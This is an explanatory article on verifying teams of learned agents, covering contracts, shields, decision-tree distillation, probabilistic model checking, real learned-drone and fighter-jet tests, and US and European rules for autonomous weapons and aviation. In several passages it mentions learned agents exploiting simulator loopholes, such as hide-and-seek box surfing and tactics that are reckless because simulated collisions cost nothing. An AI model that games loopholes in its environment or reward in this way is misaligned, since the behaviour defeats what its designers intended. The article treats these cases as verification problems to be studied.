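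Klukas and Neary proved that if each agent meets its contracts, the combined team meets the combined contract. They also proved that their program can split a suitable description of the team's job into single subtasks without changing the job. To measure whether learned policies meet their contracts, they estimated each success rate from 128 trials, and they point out that these estimates do not certify the worst case. Even 128 successes in a row are limited evidence, because a policy that fails 2.3% of the time would succeed in all 128 trials about 5% of the time. The trials also sampled starting states, whereas the contract concerns the worst one.

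The theorem also relies on the strong assumption that only the agent or group assigned to the current subtask acts, while all others follow an idle policy that does not interfere. This holds in the maze because pieces can share a cell, but in a warehouse an idle robot can block an aisle. The assumption removes most of the interaction that makes teams hard to verify, including two robots entering a doorway at once. Klukas and Neary plan to relax this assumption and to let agents work on several subtasks at the same time.

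In three other benchmarks, all five training runs ended with an observed success rate of 100%. Training took a seventh to an eleventh of the time three other methods needed, but this is weak evidence that contracts speed up learning. The timing runs were short, did not measure how long each method took to reach a given success rate, and compared a simple table-based learner with neural networks.

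### Where the contracts and models come from

Brorholt and colleagues wrote their promises by hand and call finding them "an art". Adalat and colleagues' program searches for promises automatically, but people must first supply the statements it builds them from, such as "holder 1 is on its plate". Klukas and Neary's program needs a complete description of the job and a way to recognize when each subtask is done.

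If one component is fixed, a program can work out what that component requires of the others. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an aircraft that taxis using a neural network to process camera images. The program works backward from the states in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway to find the sequences of network outputs that could lead there. It forbids those sequences and permits all others, which gives the weakest assumption. A network satisfies this assumption if and only if it keeps the aircraft safe.

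Dai, Benini and colleagues (2017), in *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, used a learning algorithm to find an assumption Aᵢ for each robot i in a team and demonstrated the method with three real robots. Their proof rule requires each robot i to guarantee a property P if Aᵢ holds, and requires any run in which every assumption fails to satisfy P as well. The rule avoids circular reasoning because these two conditions cover every possible run.

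Both methods start with known components, but a learning team's policies do not exist yet when engineers write its contracts. For such teams, Brorholt and colleagues suggest finding promises by trial and error.

The shields in this section also need a finite model of the environment, such as a grid with a limited number of speeds. The model can leave out a great deal: Melcer and colleagues' shields prevent collisions by tracking the agents' relative positions, without modeling rewards or walls. But the model must include every movement that affects safety. A model of hide-and-seek in which agents move only by walking would have left out box surfing, and a shield computed from it could have permitted a grab that let a seeker ride a box into a forbidden area.

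*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) describes shields that agents learn without a model or a safety specification. This allows shielding in more settings, but the whole team cannot be proved safe without a model and a stated requirement.

### When a partner breaks its promise

A shield's guarantee covers any policy its agent might learn, so it still holds after retraining. One set of certified shields can therefore cover every mix of software versions in a drone fleet, provided every drone uses its shield. Melcer and colleagues state this assumption in their 2024 paper, and Adalat and colleagues' theorems apply only while every agent chooses permitted actions. The proofs do not cover a visitor's robot that has no shield.

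The damage from one broken promise depends on the contract. In the ordered line of cars, each proof relies only on cars farther back. If car 5 breaks its promise, the proofs for cars 1 to 4 behind it still hold, but those for the controlled cars ahead of it do not. In a circular contract, every agent may rely on every other, so a single broken promise can invalidate the guarantee for the whole team. In Klukas and Neary's contracts, a missed time limit counts as an ordinary failure, which the success rates allow for, but they do not account for interference from an idle agent that starts to move.

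Engineers can also check for violated assumptions while a system runs. In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed guards that switch to a fail-safe action when an input lies outside the verified regions. In their 2023 work, they use the weakest assumption as a monitor on the camera network's outputs. Such a monitor can stop a dangerous output before the aircraft acts on it. A robot that monitors its partner has less time to respond, because it can detect a violation only after the partner has moved.

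A larger safety margin makes the promise less important. Suppose both robots in the aisle drive at speed v, and robot 1 brakes at b₁ and robot 2 at b₂. If b₂ is at least as large as b₁, then, ignoring reaction time, robot 1 has to stay at least this far behind:

gap = v²/(2b₁) − v²/(2b₂)

When robot 1 follows robot 2 at 2 m/s and both brake at 1 m/s², the gap between them can be close to zero. If robot 2 violates its contract and brakes at 4 m/s², robot 1 needs a gap of 1.5 meters. With a gap of 2 meters, robot 1 can stop in time even if robot 2 stops instantly, so robot 1's proof no longer has to assume a limit on robot 2's braking, only that robot 2 will not reverse.

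## Checking a decision tree in place of the network, 2018 to 2026

A shield works without anyone examining the networks it controls. Engineers can instead train a decision tree to copy a network's choices, a process called distillation, and then check the tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For a warehouse robot, the first question might be whether the cell ahead is occupied and, if it isn't, the second might be whether the robot is next to the doorway. Each path from the first question to an action, or leaf, is a simple rule that ordinary checking tools can process.

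Any proof is then about the tree, and it applies to the network only as far as the two behave alike. This limit doesn't matter if engineers let the tree control the robot in place of the network.

### Copying one network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced the standard method for a single agent, called VIPER:

1. The trained network performs the task while the program records each state and the network's action.
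2. The program trains a tree on these records.
3. The tree performs the task. For each state it reaches, the program looks up what the network would have done and adds this to the records.
4. The program trains a new tree on all the records and returns to step 3. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

Step 3 is needed because a tree's small mistakes can lead it into states that the network never visits. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive:

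w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if the first action is a. The weight w is large at an occupied doorway, where the worst move causes a collision, and small in an empty aisle, where even the worst move reduces the return only slightly.

Bastani and colleagues show why counting disagreements between policies can mislead. In a corridor with a large reward behind a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller reward at the right end, the best policy walks left and turns in at the door. If the task lasts about 200 steps, a policy that always walks left agrees with the best one 99.5% of the time, differing only at the door, but earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the best one almost everywhere, yet earns nearly as much.

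Trees are much faster to check than networks. For a version of the video game Pong, one test measured how far the inputs could change before a policy's action changed. This took under 3 seconds per state for a tree with 769 nodes. For a network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and gave no answer within an hour on the fifth.

In a simpler version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes achieved a perfect score in 50 test games, but the verifier found a starting position from which the tree lost. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not lose from this position, though the researchers could not rule out other failures. They fixed the tree by adding one question, then proved that the new tree never loses. A copy can therefore have a flaw that the original lacks, and the reverse may also be true.

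Bastani and colleagues also proved that a tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart for ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested six high-scoring tree policies on a similar task, three of them made with VIPER. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps but could not prove any of them safe for 200. One VIPER tree failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

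### Copying a team

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to teams with two algorithms. The simpler one, IVIPER, trains each agent's tree while its partners still use their networks, so the finished trees have to work together without having been trained together. The second, MAVIPER, grows all the trees together, one level at a time. It predicts what the partners' finished trees will do and drops training examples in which too few agents would choose correctly.

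In one game, two defenders must cover two targets, only one of which is real. Each MAVIPER defender's tree relied mostly on the position of a different target, while both IVIPER trees relied mainly on the real one. The MAVIPER defenders' success rate against a range of opponents was 44 percentage points higher. The trees used at most six tests to choose each action, so a person could read them. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) matched the best earlier results in much less computing time by choosing training examples according to how much the whole team's action matters.

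Milani and colleagues intended the trees to be used in place of the networks, so they measured how well the trees performed rather than how often the trees matched the networks.

### Probabilities instead of yes or no

If drones start in random positions, engineers may want to know how likely a collision is. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can calculate this from a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to each other one. Once every agent's policy is fixed, a team in a finite simulated world forms such a chain. The checker solves an equation for the collision probability x(s) from each state:

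x(s) = Σ T(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over next states s′

The probability of an eventual collision, x, is 1 in a collision state and 0 in a state from which no collision can follow. Suppose two robots meet at the doorway. At each step, one goes through with probability 0.9, both wait with probability 0.09, and both enter and collide with probability 0.01. Then x = 0.01 + 0.09x, so x is about 0.011. The pair exceeds a 1% limit on that probability, although the risk at each step is exactly 1%.

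PRISM models consist of variables and rules such as "if the cell ahead is occupied, stay". Each leaf of a decision tree gives one such rule, but a neural network has no comparable list.

A checker can also run the networks themselves instead of trees. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, built a tool that runs the network in each state the agent can reach and adds to the model only the states that the chosen action can lead to. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, extended it to several agents. The extended tool calculated in 47 seconds that three agents collecting coins on a 4-by-4 grid had a 36% chance of colliding. This method avoids the errors a tree can make in copying a network, but these agents took turns and saw the whole state. Checking a full battle in a model of the game *Pokémon* was still unfinished after 24 hours.

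### Five drones and eighteen requirements

Farooq and Iqbal used decision trees to check their communicating search drones. Trees trained on the drones' raw readings matched the networks only 78.2% of the time. Trees trained on 50 features the researchers computed, such as the distance to the edge of the grid and the time left, matched 97.9% of the time for five drones and 96.8% for seven. Each tree contains about 1,800 questions, so people can follow single routes through it but can hardly understand the whole tree.

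A program translates the trees into PRISM's language using only whole numbers. For example, "is the distance at most 3.5?" becomes "is the squared distance at most 12?" The two questions are equivalent because 3.5² is 12.25 and squared distances on a grid are whole numbers. To account for the trees' errors in copying the network, the model replaces a leaf's action with a random one about as often as the network disagreed with that leaf on test data.

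To get a figure for the whole team, the researchers added up the results of their pairwise checks:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide), summed over all pairs

This is called the union bound. It holds even if the collisions are related, because the sum can count an episode more than once but can't miss one. The total for ten pairs was 0.3%. For three drones, PRISM could also check the whole team at once, which gave 0.10%, close to the sum of 0.12%.

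The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. For six requirements, the researchers compared the result with 10,000 simulated episodes of the original networks.

| Requirement | Limit | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone leaves the area | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep their minimum separation | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
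| The team captures a target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all targets in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they verify "a probabilistic abstraction, not neural policies directly", and rely on the simulations to connect the two. Their case is reasonable. The networks did slightly better than the trees on all six requirements, and removing the random actions from the model changed the collision estimate only from 0.3% to 0.25%. A full check of five drones takes 52 minutes, so engineers could repeat it after every software change. The trees also help explain failures. For example, the drones did not divide roles as much as required, and Farooq and Iqbal traced this to decisions based mainly on the nearest target and the number of drones in range.

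However, the simulations are better evidence about the networks' collision rate than the trees are. About 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes put the rate between roughly 0.1% and 0.3%, without any copying or pairing. The trees are more useful for finding why something goes wrong and which situations to simulate next.

### How much the trees leave open

At a disagreement rate of 2.1%, each tree differs from its network about four times in a 200-step episode, or about 21 times for the team of five. According to Farooq and Iqbal, only 7% of the disagreements happen within two cells of another drone. That is still about three every two episodes for the team. They trained the trees to minimize the plain count of disagreements, the measure that fails in the corridor example.

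They also give a worst-case formula. If a tree and its network start from the same state and make the same choices, they have the same episode. The results can differ only if there is a disagreement at some step, so

network's collision probability ≤ tree's collision probability + H · ε

where H is the number of steps and ε the disagreement rate. This gives 0.003 + 200 · 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the formula says nothing here, as the researchers point out. For five drones, any of which may disagree, the second term should be five times as large. To keep the total under 1%, the trees could then disagree with the networks in at most 7 of every million decisions.

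The pairwise probabilities are also estimates, because the drones outside each pair follow sampled behavior, which the researchers grouped into 48 kinds of situation. Half of the situations that occurred have 87 samples or fewer. A reaction that a drone shows 1% of the time has about a 42% chance of not appearing in 87 independent samples. The union bound is mathematically correct, but its result here is not a guaranteed limit because it is a sum of estimates.

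Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error of each pair's estimate at 0.08 percentage points. For seven drones, they multiply this by 21 pairs to get 1.68 points and conclude that the total stays well below the 1% limit. But 1.68 alone exceeds that limit, and adding the estimated 0.41% gives 2.09%. Even for five drones, the total would be 0.3 + 10 · 0.08 = 1.1%. The 0.08 seems to come from a test in which halving the sample shifted the whole team's estimate by that much. It may therefore be too pessimistic for a single pair, but one such test also cannot establish a worst case.

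For larger teams, the union bound can exceed the limit even if every estimate is exact. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so at about 0.03% per pair the bound is about 1.35%. The method could then no longer confirm that the team is safe, although it might still be.

Some of the reported results also contradict each other. One requirement is that the team captures at least three targets with a probability of at least 70%. Another is that it captures all targets within 200 steps with a probability of at least 50%. Both describe the same event, because there are only three targets and every episode ends by step 200. Yet the trees reportedly meet the first requirement and reach only 43.8% on the second.

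The connectivity result has a similar problem. The drones supposedly start in random cells and form an unbroken network throughout 94.3% of episodes. But at most 196 of the other 399 cells are within a drone's range of eight cells. A given drone would therefore start out of range of all four others in at least 6.6% of episodes, yet supposedly only 5.7% fail. Either the starting positions or the requirements must differ from their description, so the count of 16 is uncertain until someone checks the code.

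Farooq and Iqbal attribute their 1% collision limit to a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which they say requires a probability below 1% for loss of separation in drone operations. They cite a 1983 edition, but the current one, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), contains no such figure. It advises human pilots on how to watch for other aircraft, including drones, and is neither mandatory nor a regulation. The 1% limit is best treated as the researchers' own choice. It is not strict, since even at 0.3% per episode, a team flying ten missions a day would have a collision about once a month.

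### From an estimate to a proof

To prove something about the networks, a verifier would have to find every action that a network might take in the situations covered by each leaf. The PRISM model would then allow all these actions instead of only the tree's choice, and PRISM would compute the highest collision probability any combination of them could produce. Julian and Kochenderfer used the same idea, letting their aircraft follow any advisory possible in a cell. The result would hold even where the tree and a network disagree, because the model would include the network's action. But if a network turns left in one part of a leaf and right in another, the model would allow both turns everywhere in the leaf, which could cause false alarms. The verifier would also have to cover the networks' memory states.

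The sampled neighbors would need replacing too. Farooq and Iqbal suggest giving PRISM a range for each probability instead of a single estimate, and expect this to raise the collision figure to about 0.8%. The ranges would be 99% confidence intervals, so the result would be a statistical guarantee at best. Farooq and Iqbal also suggest contracts, such as a requirement that a drone within three cells of another send a warning at least 90% of the time. Somebody would then have to prove that the networks meet this requirement.

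Engineers could avoid much of this work by using the trees to control the drones, as Milani and colleagues intended for their own trees. How closely the trees match the networks would then affect only performance, and the model would no longer need random actions at the leaves. The drones would still need a checkable rule for choosing messages, because the trees copy only the drones' movements. With three drones, PRISM can check all the trees together, so the model doesn't need sampled neighbors. Larger teams would need a sound way to split the check.

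## Learned tactics on real drones and aircraft, and the evidence behind them

Farooq and Iqbal's search drones exist only in simulation, like most trained teams. Since 2020, a few learned policies have flown real drones and a fighter jet. Engineers trusted them because of contests, flight tests, limits on maneuvers and pilots ready to take over, and do not appear to have relied on proofs about the networks.

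### From a simulated dogfight to a fighter jet

In 2019 and 2020, the US defense research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020) reports that eight teams first flew against five opponents written at Johns Hopkins University. According to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, each aircraft had only a gun that fired straight ahead, so a program had to point the whole aircraft at its opponent.

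A reinforcement learning agent from Heron Systems won the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that the agent charged opponents head-on and sometimes shot them down in a single pass. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs. On August 20, 2020, the agent beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, although the pilot had watched the earlier fights and tried to counter its attack.

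Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the two aircraft may collide. Pilots already know the tactic, so it hardly passes the foresight test for emergence, and outsiders cannot apply the reward test without Heron's reward function. Simulated collisions put no lives at risk, so the agent had no reason to be as cautious as a pilot. It also received its opponent's exact position, which real sensors do not provide.

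The contest result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that wins only 55% of its fights against a given pilot would still win five in a row about 5% of the time. The reported amount of training may also be overstated. DIGIT reports more than 4 billion simulations, which *AI Versus Ace* describes as 4 billion dogfights, equal to roughly 12 years of combat experience. Twelve years is about 380 million seconds, which would leave less than a tenth of a second per dogfight. The figures would be consistent if the 4 billion were simulator steps, at about ten per second, in which case the agent fought far fewer battles. DARPA did not treat the contest as proof of readiness. Its program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, called it a first step toward trust, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).

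The next step was the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose software can imitate other aircraft. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, then the program's manager, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced these fights in April 2024 but did not disclose who won.

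Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft's own software also hands control back to the pilot when the flight goes beyond set limits. The agents had to follow the same training rules as human pilots.

A safety pilot has little time to act in such a fight. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in about 1.1 seconds, and a half-second reaction would have taken nearly half of that time. The automatic limits and the training rules therefore matter more than the pilot's switch at close range.

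The program made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if none had needed an intervention, a policy that needs one on 13% of flights would have about a 5% chance of completing 21 flights without one. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period, so the flights did not all test the same system.

The tools that Akinwande and colleagues compared could not have verified the whole flight. An aircraft's position, orientation and their rates of change make up 12 state variables, and the largest system on which any of the tools succeeded had six.

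The X-62A flights also provide little evidence about teams, since a single learned agent faced a human opponent. DARPA's follow-up program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, targets groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range, starting with crewed F-16s, but this is a goal rather than a flight result. In Europe, the aircraft maker Saab and the software company Helsing reported in June 2025 that an AI agent had flown a Gripen E fighter on three test flights, including long-range practice engagements against another Gripen. A pilot was on board, and again only one aircraft had a learned policy.

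### Small drones that learned together

Jointly trained teams of real drones have flown, but the drones were small and their tasks simple. In 2021, Sumeet Batra and colleagues trained teams of eight quadrotors (four-propeller drones) in simulation. Each drone's network received the drone's own motion and the relative positions and speeds of its neighbors, and directly set the thrust of the four motors. In simulation, the drones broke formation to let a moving obstacle through and then closed up again, and they coordinated when chasing a target. The reward penalized collisions, so avoiding one another does not count as emergent, but the reward did not specify how a formation should open and close.

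The researchers then ran the policy on real quadrotors without further training, and the drones held their positions and swapped places. These flights show that motor control and basic avoidance carried over to real drones, but not that the more striking group maneuvers would have.

In 2024, Zhehui Huang and colleagues, a group that overlapped with Batra's, added obstacles. They reported simulations with 32 drones and obstacle densities of up to 80%, and real flights with eight drones and a density of 20%. The real flights were a much easier test than the simulations, because eight drones form only 28 pairs that could collide, while 32 form 496. Neither project proved that the drones would not collide.

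Racing lets us compare learning alone with learning against others. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues raced a drone called Swift against three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Swift had trained alone on the course and could not perceive its rival. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, and another four from hitting a gate. Before the final training, its designers had corrected the simulator with data from real flights, which improved the physics but gave Swift no experience of other drones.

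In 2025, Vineet Pasumarti, Lorenzo Bianchi and Antonio Loquercio trained two racing drones against each other with a reward based on winning. The drones learned to overtake and to block, though the reward had no term for either. Both tactics are common in human racing, so they were not very surprising.

The more surprising result concerned the move to real drones. A common way to prepare for it is to vary the simulated physics at random during training, so that the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average return over many slightly different drones:

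maximize E[J(π, ξ)] over random physical parameters ξ

Here ξ might include the drone's mass and the strength of its motors. The researchers used the same simulator, random variation and hardware for drones trained to compete and drones trained alone to make progress along the course. The competing drones' policies transferred more reliably, possibly because an agent with a rival in its way cannot depend on a single fast line through the gates and so practices recovering from a wider range of positions. These policies also coped to some extent with opponents they had not met in training. The results are encouraging, but they come from races between two drones and don't test cooperation within a team.

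Drone volleyball comes closer to teamwork. In a 2025 project, Ruize Zhang and colleagues trained teams of three simulated drones to play against each other. The drones first learned separate skills, such as hitting the ball. A central policy then learned which skill each drone should use, and finally both levels trained together through self-play. The researchers saw drones switch roles and move into coordinated formations, and their teams won 82.9% of games on average against the alternatives. These results come from simulation, and the choice of strategy was not decentralized. In a related project, a single real drone learned to juggle a ball and averaged 311 hits in a row, which shows that the basic skill works on real hardware but doesn't test the team tactics.

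The largest physical swarm among these examples has the smallest robots. Mi and colleagues cite work in which 200 micro-robots learned to carry cargo together, much as ants do. Lasers drive the robots, so a computer outside the swarm carries out every command. Mistakes by such robots do little harm, which makes experiments with hundreds of them possible.

Some applications have not reached hardware. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Planetary Exploration*, Menor de Oñate and van Kampen (2026) trained robots to search unknown terrain for points of interest. The robots shared one policy, sensed their surroundings with a simulated laser scanner and did not send messages. The reward was simple and came mostly from finding targets, yet the robots learned to cooperate. They could also search with swarm sizes and in landscapes not used in training.

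Their simulator is two-dimensional and forgives collisions with obstacles. At each step a robot chooses how far to move, up to two units in each direction. If the move would take it into an obstacle, the simulator leaves it where it was:

(x, y)ₜ = (x, y)ₜ₋₁

In the simulator, a robot that hits a rock receives a penalty but can try again on the next step. A real rover could lose a wheel, so a policy that occasionally bumps into rocks may score well in simulation and fail on Mars. As with box surfing, the problem is what the simulator permits. Menor de Oñate and van Kampen place the policy one level above the control of each robot's motion and do not present it as ready for a mission. They cite a study that rates most of the technologies needed for planetary swarms at readiness levels 3 to 5, and some at 1 or 2, on a scale where 9 means proven in actual missions.

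### What the Pentagon asks for

The main US policy for armed systems is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department first issued the policy in November 2012 and has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

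The directive requires "rigorous" verification and realistic testing, which must give sufficient confidence that a system works as expected against opponents who adapt. Such opponents were a problem for Go programs and Capture the Flag agents, which did well until somebody studied their habits. The tests must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but the directive does not specify how to do it. A statistic chosen in advance, such as the number of locked ramps in hide-and-seek, would hardly be enough.

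The directive calls for changed software to be verified with the best methods available to the department, and with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. It sets no acceptable failure rate, but makes an under secretary responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A developer could include a mathematical proof in the evidence, but verification does not require one.

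One requirement is that a weapon must complete each engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. This would suit formal verification well because it becomes a safety property once the limits are written as numbers. It can also be checked separately for each drone, unlike a ban on collisions within the swarm.

The directive also states that reducing failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Like the two warehouse robots that never move, a system that never engages targets may be safe, but it does not do its job.

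### Retesting after a change

The rules on changes are the most relevant part for learned policies.

| What changes | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Anything, after initial operational testing | Suitable verification and tests to ensure that critical safety features have not become worse |
| An operating state is new or revised | Additional tests of behavior in that state, as the testing director decides |
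| The ways in which the system can move between operating states | Possibly a new operational test of the whole system |
| Algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them | A new review by senior officials before formal development, and another before fielding |

These rules fit conventional software better than neural networks. Suppose a drone's listed operating states are "search", "approach", "attack" and "return". Retraining can change what the drone does in all four without adding a state or transition. The directive defines an operating state broadly, as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, so a tester could define the states more finely. But a network's behavior may change anywhere in its range of inputs, so testers would still have to choose which inputs to test.

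Retraining drone 2 in a team can also change what drone 1 does, a case the directive does not mention. If the whole swarm counts as one weapon system, the retraining is a change to that system, and the rules apply. If each drone counts as a separate system, drone 2 is at most part of drone 1's operational environment, and the directive requires monitoring that environment for changes that call for new tests. Treating the swarm as one system would be the safer reading.

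Before fielding the weapon, developers must also show that it can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Each correction to a learned policy produces a new policy, which also has to be tested.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets selected by an operator, are exempt from the senior review, as are several kinds of supervised defensive systems. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous only because of policy. The amount of review such a weapon gets depends on how people intend to use its software, even though the risk of unexpected behavior depends partly on what the software can do.

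Little is public about how the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed. This makes claims about learned swarms hard to check. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions drone swarms that can reach their targets with little human input, but does not say how they were trained. Drones can swarm by following hand-written rules, as simulated birds did in 1987, so a report of a swarm in use is not evidence that its members learned together.

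### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. Tan described the update as still pending in late July. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, still described it as something to be done in early September, the week of the deadline.

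The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. A formal proof covers only the conditions in its model, so it could support a claim of reliability but would not by itself establish robustness in this sense. The memorandum also orders the intelligence and defense agencies to submit standard testing and verification methods within 120 days.

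Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary on June 12, worried that a rapid revision of the directive could shorten testing and verification. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Both views are compatible with the directive's text. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, but a short test program may still miss rare failures.

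Some of the public debate misdescribes the 2023 directive. Its section on testing refers twice to systems with AI capabilities, although NOTUS writes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That criticism is fair only in that the section sets goals without prescribing methods. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that fire without further human input. A defense official therefore misdescribed it in telling NOTUS that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive.

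A Senate bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS. It would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. As of June 2026, the bill had not reached the Senate floor. Incident reports would be particularly useful for teams with learned policies, because they could reveal strategies testers had not thought to look for.

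### European aviation guidance

Civil aviation rules require more detailed evidence, but they have been slower to cover systems that learn by trial and error. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in data without such answers. The agency left reinforcement learning to later work.

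The gap has a technical reason. The guidance asks developers to define a system's operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and measure performance on separate test data. For a network that recognizes runways, engineers can collect the images first and check whether they include fog, snow and night landings. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data while it learns, and the data change with its policy.

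In a team, the data also depend on each agent's partners. Records of the first 300 million games of hide-and-seek would not have contained a seeker riding a box, so a check that those games were representative could have passed without covering the situation that mattered most. Developers could instead freeze the finished policies and collect new data from them, which would bring the task closer to what the guidance already covers, but they would have to collect the data again whenever they replaced a member of the team.
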